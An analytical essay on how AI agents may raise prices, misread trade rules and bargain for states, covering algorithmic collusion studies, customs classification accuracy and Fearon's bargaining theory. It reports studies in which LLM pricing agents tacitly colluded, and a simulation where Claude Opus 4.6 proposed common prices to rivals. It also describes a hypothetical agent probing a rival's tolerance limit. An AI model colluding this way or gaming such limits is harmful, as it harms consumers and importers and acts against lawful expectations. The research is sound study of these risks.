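*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a result by the economists Brown and MacKay, who showed that prices rise for all sellers when some can reprice faster than others. The result holds for simple fixed rules, so prices can rise this way without learning or collusion.

In a constructed example, two sellers have no production costs, and each sells 120 − 2 × its own price + the other's price units. If they set prices at the same moment, each charges $40 and earns $3,200. If instead one seller, Slow, sets its price once a week, while the other, Fast, can reprice within the hour, Fast's most profitable price is a quarter of (120 + Slow's price). Slow knows that a higher price will pull Fast's price up, so it charges $42.86, and Fast follows with $40.71. Slow earns about $3,214 and Fast about $3,315.

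A stricter rule does more harm. Suppose Fast's owner programs it to match Slow's price exactly, which might look like a promise to customers. If p is the common price, Slow's sales are then 120 − 2p + p = 120 − p, and its best price is $60, the monopoly price.

The matching rule works only if Slow believes Fast will follow it. When Slow charges $60, Fast could earn more by charging $45. Software makes the commitment easier to believe, since nobody at Fast has to decide each time to pass up the extra profit. States could do something similar. If one state that exports a metal published a rule tying its export tax to a rival exporter's, the rival would gain little by cutting its own tax to win customers.

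### Language models as sellers

Q-learning's slowness made it hard to imagine firms using it to collude by accident. Fish and colleagues therefore put language models in the same kind of market. Each agent received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers did not tell it the demand formula or that its competitor was a program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

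They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 periods per run. The first set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first set. With the second, the average price was about $1.69, and the profit gain on Calvano and colleagues' measure was about 55 per cent. A business owner could easily write either set without thinking about competition law.

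The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars, erased its other notes and ran the period again. The agents then charged about 4 cents more. Plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices by about as much. Erasing the notes may also have affected prices, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the opposite results show that the content of the plan mattered.

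The evidence that the agents actually punished price cuts is weaker. Under the first version of the instructions, a $1 price cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about 10 cents by the other in the next period. Under the second version, the other agent's cut was about 2 cents. Both agents' prices also tended to persist from one period to the next, so responses faded gradually.

The problem persists in better models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the first set of instructions, using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was $1.79, and the profit gain was about 43 per cent. Their follow-up work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

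An owner might ask the model beforehand whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not. But that answer was about agreeing on prices with competitors, which the agents in the experiment never did.

Agents that can send messages may go further. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) discusses a simulated business run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the testing company Andon Labs reported on in February 2026. The model came much closer to forming an explicit cartel. It proposed common prices to rival agents and left a written record of the coordination, later noting that "my pricing coordination worked".

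### Trading algorithms

Traders with private information face a similar temptation. If several speculators learn that a share is underpriced, each can buy heavily at once, but their purchases push up the price and eliminate the profit. They would earn more over time if they all bought cautiously. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the speculators in a simulated market with Q-learning programs, which sustained higher profits "without agreement, communication, or intent".

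*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes two ways the programs reached this result. Which one appears depends on noise, the amount of trading unrelated to the share's value. When there is little noise, the programs can tell from the price that somebody is trading aggressively. They learn that pushing the price past a threshold makes the others trade aggressively too, so they hold back.

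When noise is high, an aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of the strategy's value and stops trying it, even though it would be profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, neither route led to collusion.

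On the stricter definition, only the route through threats is collusion. But the other route weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that firms would quickly drop software that learns badly. As Goldstein told Fortune (2025), the programs' restraint is "good for them" in the long run. An owner who sees unusually high profits has little reason to look for a mistake. Other investors lose under both routes, because trading without moving the price becomes harder and prices reveal less about what shares are worth.

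Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied programs that plan by predicting how a trade now will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, which Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented in October, describes a market where some investors buy simply because a price has risen. After good news, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the share's true value. Those investors then buy too, and the programs sell to them. Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe a "crash-like reversal" at the end. Collusion that starts quietly can therefore end in a sudden fall like those seen in flash crashes.

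All this evidence comes from simulation, and the main difficulty is whether the simulated market resembles the real one. Goldstein considers the evidence credible for real markets because the programs, unlike people, cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory, but that does not resolve this difficulty. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research on pricing, describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the market they had trained in to another. Goldstein also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

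Some officials are worried nonetheless. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). He had already warned in a May 2024 speech that unconstrained profit-seeking could lead to collusion (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). This is consistent with his warnings, which were about what could happen.

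### How easily collusion breaks down

Critics doubt that real firms would train a program for hundreds of thousands of periods while it tried bad prices on actual customers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is important in commercial pricing. Calvano and colleagues conceded that the time scale was an open issue, though their programs began raising prices long before they finished learning. Newer methods are quicker. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs using neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning programs in some runs. Language models need no training on the specific market.

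Another objection is that the programs never learned properly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to too little exploration. Other researchers have found that Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude. This is a strong reason not to treat every high price as collusion, but it is less convincing against Calvano and colleagues' main result, because they checked how much profit the programs were missing and found very little.

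Real markets also contain different kinds of sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested mixes of sellers using agents built on a DeepSeek model, running each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. "Patient" agents were told to value future profits, and "short-sighted" agents were told to value only the current round.

| Sellers | Price above $1.47 | Did prices settle? |
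|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | Yes |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | Yes |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% | Yes |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% | No |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% | Yes |
| Three patient agents | 36% | Yes |
| Four patient agents | 11% | Yes |
| Five patient agents | 3% | No |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program was especially disruptive, apparently because neither could use the other's signals.

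Adding sellers made it harder for the agents to settle on a price, but it may not have restored full competition. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although more sellers should lower the competitive price. In the same demand model, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31. The five agents' lowest price averaged $1.51 in the last round, about 15 per cent above that.

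Instructions can also reduce collusion. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often made almost no profit. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. An owner who knows about the problem can therefore reduce it. But when Fish and colleagues told sellers that early profits are better than later ones, which in theory should weaken collusion, the average price barely changed.

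Different kinds of algorithm can learn to collude, though collusion is not inevitable. It is more likely when there are few sellers, when everyone can see prices, and when the sellers' systems are similar and give heavy weight to future profits. Markets for some minerals have fewer sellers than most consumer markets.

### Two exporters of one mineral

In this hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, mine nearly all of a mineral that other countries need for batteries. Each government lets an AI agent set its export quota every quarter and instructs it to maximise the country's long-run profit from the mineral. The agents see each other's published quotas but exchange no messages, and nobody has told either to create a shortage.

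Mining costs $10 per kilogram. The world price, in dollars per kilogram, is 130 minus the combined quotas in thousands of tonnes. If each agent chose the best quota for the current quarter, given the other's, each country would export 40,000 tonnes. The price would be $50, and each country would earn $1.6 billion. If the agents instead settled on 30,000 tonnes each, the price would rise to $70, and each country would earn $1.8 billion.

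Importers now pay $4.2 billion each quarter instead of $4 billion, and receive 25% less of the mineral. If we count what the missing tonnes would have been worth to them, they lose $1.4 billion each quarter, while the exporters together gain only $0.4 billion.

Either exporter could do better for one quarter by selling more. The table shows what happens if A does this in the second quarter and the agents have learned to respond with two quarters of higher quotas.

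| Quarter | A's quota (thousand tonnes) | B's quota (thousand tonnes) | Price per kg | A's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | $70 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | $55 | 2,025 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | $50 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | $50 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | $70 | 1,800 |

Over quarters 2 to 4, A earns $5,225 million, less than the $5,400 million it would have earned by keeping to the low quota, so its agent has no reason to exceed it again.

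Experiments with sellers that choose quantities give this story some support. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning programs held back output. The programs held back even more when they had no memory and could not punish rivals, so poor learning may explain much of the result. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several goods divided the market between them. Two states that sell several minerals might similarly divide them, with each dominating some and leaving the rest to its rival.

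Time is a greater obstacle. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of patient agents took about 195 rounds to meet the test for stable prices, which required 100 steady rounds. At one quota per quarter, even the other 95 would take almost 24 years. Agents could settle sooner only if they had trained in a simulation or already treated price wars as costly, as the language models did.

Secrecy between rivals would also make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues derive the patience that it requires when a seller may not notice its rival's cheating. If the penalty is a permanent return to competition, the condition is

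δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ × (C − N)).

D is the profit from cheating, C the profit from colluding, N the competitive profit and ρ the chance that the rival notices. With the figures above, δ must be at least 0.53 if B always notices A's extra exports, and at least 0.92 if B notices one time in ten. So publishing quotas, which would help outsiders follow the exchange, would also help the two agents keep supplies short.

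### What an investigator could prove

An investigator working for the importers could show that the mineral was scarce and expensive. To show that the price was above the competitive level, the investigator would need estimates of mining costs and demand, which A and B would dispute. They could also say that they were conserving a limited resource or protecting the land around their mines.

The record of quotas might contain no other useful evidence. If both agents expect to be punished for cheating, neither cheats, so the threat that sustains the arrangement never appears in the data. Even if A had once raised its quota and B had followed, both might have been reacting to the same forecast of demand.

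With a copy of B's agent, the investigator could rewind it to an earlier quarter, feed it a false report that A had raised its quota, and see how it responded. That could prove that B's agent retaliates. Proving collusion in the stricter sense would also require A's agent, to show that each was choosing its best reply to the other's threats, and two rival governments are unlikely to both hand over their agents.

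Intent would be even harder to prove. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before acting against collusion. Here they would find no message, and each government's instruction would mention only profit. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* expresses doubt that intent in the traditional sense can apply to an AI agent at all. An investigator might still prove that officials saw the profits, understood where they came from and left the agents running. In a speech that Fish and colleagues quote, the American antitrust official Daniel Glad told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but it would be harder to hold a foreign ministry to that standard.

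Importing states might do better to challenge the quotas themselves. World Trade Organization rules prohibit most export quotas, with exceptions for purposes such as conservation, so a state could bring a complaint without having to show that the two agents had colluded.

Either exporter could end the shortage by raising its quota and keeping it high, but both are earning more than they would by competing. The countries that want the exchange to end don't control either agent. In a runaway tariff exchange, by contrast, both governments are losing, so both have a reason to stop.

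## When machines interpret another state's rules

Two states' AI systems could do harm by misreading each other's rules, even without colluding. Somebody must decide which goods, companies and contracts a trade rule covers before it has any effect, and exporters, banks and customs officers increasingly use software to help them decide.

Suppose state A raises its duty on ordinary hybrid cars to 30 per cent but leaves the duty on plug-in hybrids at 10 per cent. Exporters in state B set their classification software to find the lowest lawful duty. The software classes doubtful models as plug-ins, and the share of B's hybrids declared that way rises from 20 to 45 per cent in a month. A's fraud detector links the jump to smuggling and raises the risk score of every car from B. B's trade ministry sees A's officers holding cars with correct papers and concludes that A has set up a hidden trade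 barrier. Each government has inferred the other's intentions from something no official there decided.

### How well language models classify goods

More than 200 customs administrations use the Harmonized System, a list of numerical codes for traded goods. The first six digits are the same everywhere, and countries can add more of their own. The code determines the duty on a product and can determine whether export controls apply.

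A single detail can change a product's customs code. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a plug-in hybrid SUV with a 2.5-litre petrol engine. Software that classifies the car mainly by its engine may choose 8703.23, for cars with only a petrol engine. If it takes account of the electric motor but not the plug, it may choose 8703.40, for hybrids that drivers cannot charge from a socket. The correct code is 8703.60.

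Language models did poorly at assigning customs codes to products in 2025. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 632 products from online shops, using the sellers' messy descriptions. Giving one leading agent the decision rules that human experts use lowered its score by three percentage points. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) used 200 rulings in which US customs had settled a product's code. They work for a firm that sells tariff software, and they trained their own model on thousands of other rulings.

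| System | Test | Correct to six digits | Correct to ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, built on GPT-5 | 632 online products | 62% | 47% |
| Human experts | 632 online products | not reported | 95% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 200 US rulings | 55.5% | 25% |
| Model trained on US rulings | 200 US rulings | 57.5% | 40% |

These scores are now out of date. In January 2026 the software firm Harmonize.ai got 193 of the same 200 rulings right to ten digits, according to its page *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*. Its system could search some 74,000 US customs rulings, and the test was drawn from the same kind of document, so the score may overstate how well it would classify a new product.

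For relations between states, how often two systems disagree matters as much as how often each is right. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on disagreement. The researchers, several of whom work for China's customs administration, built a system that takes a language model through six fixed steps. They ran it on the 632 online products with two models from the same family. The models chose different six-digit codes for 143 products (23 per cent), although they followed the same steps and consulted the same tariff.

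The better model's answers differed from the test's official answers on 226 products. A customs-trained expert reviewed these and sided with the model on 96 and with the official answer on 34. On another 83, the expert thought professionals could reasonably disagree. For example, an HDMI cable could fall under either of two codes for electrical cables, and the code for a halter-neck bodysuit varies with national practice. The expert saw another language model's opinion before judging, which may have biased the results towards the model. Still, the review suggests that many disagreements would remain even if the software made no mistakes, because the rules allow more than one reasonable answer.

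Customs offices process more than a billion declarations a year, so disagreement on just 1 per cent would affect over ten million.

Mistakes are more serious in export controls, where a wrong code could let military technology be exported without a licence. IAPS gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, a few example questions from this field. The model identified an AI chip board from a photograph and combined definitions from different parts of the regulations, but it sometimes relied on hints in the question. IAPS called the results promising but did not measure accuracy. It also argued that checking a classification takes as much work as making one. If so, having people review every answer would save no labour, and a government would gain time only by leaving some of the software's answers unchecked.

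### How wording changes a legal answer

Codes come with detailed notes, but treaties and sanctions also use ordinary words such as "control" and "support", which software may interpret differently depending on how someone phrases the question.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In a similar example, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, a child is later injured on it, and the question is whether the insurance covers the claim. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine versions, with changes such as reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the claim was not covered. Models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

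Some versions contained double negatives that would confuse people too. But when the researchers left out the four most troublesome versions, the answers still agreed in only a third of cases. GPT-4 matched human opinion best, on the simplest version. The researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off that turned its probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a verdict, and even then the verdict matched the majority of people in only 83 per cent of disputes.

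All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and many had received little training beyond predicting text. Current models are much more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's models would contradict themselves. The study's warning about "prompt shopping" may stay relevant for longer. A person who wants a particular answer can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives it. An exporter could do this with a product description, or a ministry with a treaty clause, and then present the answer as an impartial reading.

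### Why screening software refuses lawful trade

Even software that estimates risks perfectly can block lawful trade, because its owner loses more from one kind of mistake than from the other. Let p be the chance that a payment breaks sanctions, F the penalty the bank expects if it lets a forbidden payment through, and m the profit it loses by refusing a lawful one. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

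p > m / (m + F).

If a bank earns $50 on a lawful payment and faces a $100,000 penalty for a forbidden one, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being forbidden. Nearly all the payments close to that threshold are lawful. If the bank also had to compensate customers for a $4,950 loss whenever it refused a lawful payment, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 21. Banks over-comply because they don't usually bear that loss.

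False alarms add to the problem when forbidden payments are rare. Suppose 100 payments in a million are forbidden, and the software flags 95 of them along with 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It will flag 10,094 payments, of which 9,999 are lawful. Staff can examine each one, but if that costs more than the profit on the payment, the bank saves money by refusing it. Better software that flagged only 0.1 per cent of lawful payments would cut the number of lawful payments stopped to about 1,000.

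Banks have good reason to fear penalties. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Aid organisations have long complained that banks delay or refuse payments for lawful relief work, and in December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. Cautious staff as well as name-matching programs caused these delays and refusals, so this pattern is evidence of the incentive to over-comply, not of any effect of AI.

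Firms may also withdraw from lawful trade because they cannot apply a new rule. In 2025 the United States narrowed an exemption for low-value parcels, so many more of them needed a tariff code. Yuvraj and Devarakonda report that postal operators suspended deliveries to the United States, citing the difficulty of assigning codes and completing customs documents. The suspensions affected more than thirty countries. People at the postal operators made that decision, but classification software that requires a high degree of certainty could produce the same result.

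A government may misread this kind of caution. If A's sanctions exempt medicine but banks still refuse payments for it, B's officials will see medicine imports fall. They may accuse A of a secret embargo, and A can truthfully deny having ordered one. If B's trade system automatically retaliates when imports fall, perhaps nobody will check whether the banks or A's government caused the fall.

### When obeying one state means disobeying another

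A firm may understand two states' rules correctly and still be unable to obey both. The European Union's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2018 the EU updated it to cover the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed after leaving the nuclear deal. A European company may therefore break European law if it ends a contract with an Iranian customer, or lose access to the American market if it continues. Companies face a similar risk in China, where the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

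The EU's highest court considered such a case in 2021, after the German company Telekom Deutschland cut off telephone services to Bank Melli Iran. It held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that the company was complying with American sanctions, the company has to prove otherwise. AI could make that evidence much easier to find. A log showing that software ended a contract because the customer was on an American sanctions list would help investigators understand the decision, but it would also be evidence against the company. Companies therefore have a reason to keep less informative logs, which would make the exchange harder for everyone else to explain.

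If two states' rules conflicted, software set to minimise expected penalties would follow the rules of the state whose fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, was larger. Suppose A fines firms $10 million for a breach and B fines them $8 million, and each catches half of all breaches. Every firm using the same software would follow A's rules. If B then raised its fine to $11 million, they would all switch to B's. A's government could mistake this for organised defiance and raise its own fine, and the two states could then keep raising their fines in response to each other.

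This scenario is conjecture, and real firms have other options. They can apply for a licence, split their business between subsidiaries or leave one of the markets. The blocking statute also lets firms ask permission to comply with the American rules if refusing would seriously damage their interests. These options take time and usually require a person on both sides, so an automated system that must accept or refuse a payment within seconds cannot use them.

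### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls

In autumn 2025 the United States and China widened their export controls within days of each other. On 30 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) calls it the "50% Affiliates Rule" because it covered companies at least half owned by listed firms.

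The rule required exporters to know who owned a customer as well as the customer's name. Software can compare a name with a list, but to check ownership it has to trace the customer's shareholders, their shareholders and so on. A company could come under the restrictions because a listed firm bought more of its shares, even if no official added the company to a list. Two screening programs with different ownership records could reach opposite answers about the same customer.

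The two governments might also judge the size of such a change differently. If A has listed 100 of B's companies and each owns 12 subsidiaries, an ownership rule raises the number of restricted companies from 100 to 1,300. A's officials may think they have closed a loophole that let listed companies buy through subsidiaries, while a system in B that counted restricted companies would record a thirteenfold escalation.

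China announced new controls on rare earths in October, nine days after BIS published its rule. They dramatically expanded the controls it had introduced on some of these metals in April, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The new controls covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, so foreign manufacturers also had to find out what was in their products. The timing suggests that China was responding to the affiliates rule, though officials had probably begun preparing the controls earlier and had other American measures to respond to. President Trump's tariff threat and the fall in cryptocurrency markets followed a day later.

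People made all of these decisions, and they suspended both sets of rules after Trump met Xi Jinping. The US Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, China extended its own suspension by two months. Fitzgerald reported that the two governments were formalising the extension ahead of another expected meeting between the presidents (*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

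The American rule will return automatically when the suspension ends unless officials act again. Firms that have already loaded the ownership data into their screening software could start refusing affected customers that day, without any new human decision.

### Deliberate vagueness in treaties

Some rules are deliberately unclear. Two governments that cannot agree on a number may both accept the word "reasonable", and each can then tell its voters that the agreement favours their side.

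*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a language model gives an ambiguous term a single meaning. People and courts do this too, but courts give reasons that others can challenge, while users often treat a model's answer as final. The paper mentions open clauses in diplomacy as a case where vagueness lets states with different interests cooperate. If a system gives such a clause one meaning, the parties may discover that they never agreed. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test it on a treaty.

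Suppose states A and B promise to keep customs inspections "proportionate". A's negotiators privately think this allows them to open up to 10 per cent of containers, while B's think the limit is 3 per cent. A opens 6 per cent for years, and B's officials complain but take no action. Both governments then automate the agreement. B's system is set to suspend a tariff concession whenever inspections exceed 3 per cent, so it suspends the concession on its first day, although A's behaviour has not changed. A's system, which allows 10 per cent, classifies the suspension as unprovoked.

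Models disagree about open-ended terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models judged the same situations under Anthropic's written principles for its AI. The models disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. Using one model for both states would remove the disagreement, but that model might set inspections at 5 per cent, a figure neither government had accepted.

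Brunnermeier expects AI to end a related practice in central banking called constructive ambiguity. A central bank may refuse to say whether it would rescue a failing bank, so that banks don't take greater risks in the expectation of being rescued. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents will work out the hidden policy from the central bank's past behaviour, and that ambiguity will survive only as genuine randomness within announced limits.

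Applying this to treaties is an inference and works only in part. The signatories of a vague treaty may have no shared interpretation for an AI agent to discover, unlike a central bank, which may have a hidden policy. But each state has a limit to what it will tolerate, and a rival's AI might estimate that limit from years of disputes. In the inspection example, A's system could learn that B's officials protest only above 8 per cent and raise inspections to 7.9 per cent. Responding at random would be a poor defence for B, because B would struggle to explain to a trade tribunal why it punished some breaches and ignored identical ones.

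Software can also leave a question open. The system that Wang, Tan and Chen propose can flag cases where the regulations give too little support for an answer. A treaty-monitoring system could similarly refer disputed words to officials, which would preserve useful vagueness as long as the governments had agreed not to retaliate while those officials talked.

### Finding conflicts before they do harm

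The same technology could help states find conflicting interpretations early. Brunnermeier suggests that AI could check thousands of laws and rulings for contradictions, help officials draft machine-readable rules, and test those rules for consistency. A ministry could use such tools to search for cases where a proposed sanction would force a company to break another state's law. It could then write an exemption before any company faced that conflict.

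Two customs agencies could go further by running the same product descriptions through both systems before a new tariff took effect. If the systems differed as often as the two models Zhang and colleagues compared, a trial on 10,000 products would produce about 2,300 disagreements. Officials could group these by the rule responsible and settle the most important ones. Zhang and colleagues' system quotes the tariff notes behind each answer, which would help officials see whether a disagreement came from a faulty description or an unclear rule.

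American importers can already ask customs for a binding ruling before they ship a product, and Yuvraj and Devarakonda collected more than 18,000 of these rulings. AI could let customs agencies rule in advance on far more products, but a trial can reveal conflicts only among the cases it includes.

Governments would have less reason to share their readings of sanctions or security clauses. A state that revealed which transactions its software would miss would help its rival get around the rules. A joint test of a deliberately vague treaty could reopen the dispute its wording had let both sides avoid. Each government could instead test its own reading privately before signing, so its negotiators would know which words needed a definition and which they would rather leave open.

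## How AI agents bargain for states, and when bargaining fails

Two governments can agree on what every word of a trade offer means and still fail to make a deal. They may raise tariffs and block shipments for a year, then settle on terms they could have had at the start. Conflict, in this sense, is a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred.

The standard account of how bargaining fails comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who know that fighting is harmful don't agree beforehand on terms that would avoid it. Leaders may be irrational, or other people may suffer the consequences of their decisions, but Fearon looked for reasons that would apply even to rational governments acting in their countries' interests. The same reasoning applies to trade wars because they also harm both sides.

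### The deals both sides would prefer

Suppose states A and B dispute a market that will bring profits of 100, in billions of dollars. If they fight a trade war over it, the winner takes the whole market, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side loses 10 in the process. On average, a trade war would bring

A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

A will accept any share above 50. B will accept any share above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a trade war. The range is 20 wide because a trade war would destroy 20. In general, if the prize is 1, p is A's chance of winning, and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB.

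A large difference in strength moves the range but does not remove it. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the range would be between 80 and 100. Fearon's result assumes only that there is some true probability of winning, that neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the governments can divide the prize. Since acceptable deals exist, anyone explaining a conflict has to say what stopped the two sides from finding one or agreeing to it.

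### Secrets and bluffs

One obstacle is private information, which each side has a reason to misstate. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent, but B puts its own at 70. B now expects 60 from a trade war and won't accept less, while A still wants at least 50, so no division of a prize of 100 can satisfy both. With these costs, the range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent.

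Rational governments could in principle avoid this by comparing their evidence, but each may gain by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and conceded little. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan knew the quality of its own army better than Russia did, but as Fearon points out, the Russians would have had no reason to believe what Japan said about it.

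Uncertainty about costs can have the same effect. Suppose A can make one final demand and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a trade war would cost B 30 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost B 10. B will let A have up to 90 if its cost is 30, but only up to 70 if its cost is 10. Demanding 70 is safe, but demanding 90 brings A 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, where 50 is what A gets from a trade war. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of a trade war. B could announce that its cost is only 10, but A would learn nothing, because B would say so whether or not it was true.

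AI agents could help by making private facts provable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an "unravelling" argument that applies to this example. If B can prove that its cost is 10, it will, because the proof lowers A's demand from 90 to 70. So if B offers no proof, A can treat that as a sign that B's cost is 30, demand 90 and get it. Either way, the two sides reach a deal. A government might, for example, let an agreed program inspect its mineral stocks and report only whether they would last six months. Most work on such methods is still theoretical, and both rival states would have to trust the program and the records it read.

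AI agents could also make the problem worse. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between people and AI systems. He argues that the two sides would struggle to agree on their chances of winning, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work, and because the two may analyse the same information differently. Some of this would also apply to states that bargain through AI agents. B could not inspect A's agent, so it would have trouble judging what that agent would do if B refused an offer. Two agents trained on different data might also draw different forecasts from the same public trade statistics. Fearon would class that as a limit on reasoning rather than as private information, but it could close the bargaining range just as effectively.

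More capable agents will not necessarily bluff less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that bargaining fails in these cases because of the parties' incentives, so general advances in AI may not solve the problem.

### Promises that a state may later break

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal can fail because one side would later have a reason to break it. Suppose the profits of 100 arrive as 20 a year for five years. A deal that gave A 12 a year and B 8 would bring A a total of 60 and B 40, so both would prefer it to a trade war. But B is building refineries that will raise its chance of winning a trade war to 80 per cent after the first year.

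By then, profits of 80 remain, and B could expect 0.8 × 80 − 10 = 54 from a trade war over them, but only 32 from the deal. It would therefore demand at least 54, leaving A at most 26. Even if B gave A all of the first year's profit, A would end up with at most 46. A can expect 50 from starting a trade war now, so it starts one, although the original deal would have left both better off.

Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B's growing power would do no harm if B could bind itself to the original terms, but no authority can force a state to keep its word. He links some disputes over strategic territory to the same problem. The equivalent in trade might be control of a mineral that gives its owner an advantage in the next dispute.

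AI agents could monitor a deal more closely than officials can, but that would not help here because B would break the terms openly. B would need something to lose, such as a deposit with a third country that it would forfeit by breaking the deal. If the deposit were more than 22, keeping the deal would be worth more to B than the 54 it could get by fighting. Software could check compliance every day and release the deposit in stages, provided both states trusted the software and whoever held the money. A government could also publish its negotiating agent's code to show that it would keep a promise, though it could replace the code later.

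Rapid progress in AI may create more commitment problems. Simon Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in AI capability would make bargains hard to sustain because each side would expect the balance of power to change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing over advanced AI and identifies commitment problems as the greater danger. If AI became important to economic strength, a state falling behind might prefer a trade dispute now to one in three years.

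Speed also makes it easier for agents to commit too early. Suppose A's agent binds itself to accept no less than 68, and in the same second B's agent binds itself to accept no less than 48. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than a trade war, but together they come to 116, more than the 100 available. If B's agent had waited a day, it would have seen A's demand and accepted the remaining 32, because a trade war would be worth only 30 to B. Each government therefore has a reason to let its agent commit first, so both could end up committing at once.

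### Prizes that are hard to divide

The remaining explanation is that the prize is indivisible. If the 100 came from a single licence that only one state could hold, A would get either 100 or nothing, and neither result lies between 50 and 70.

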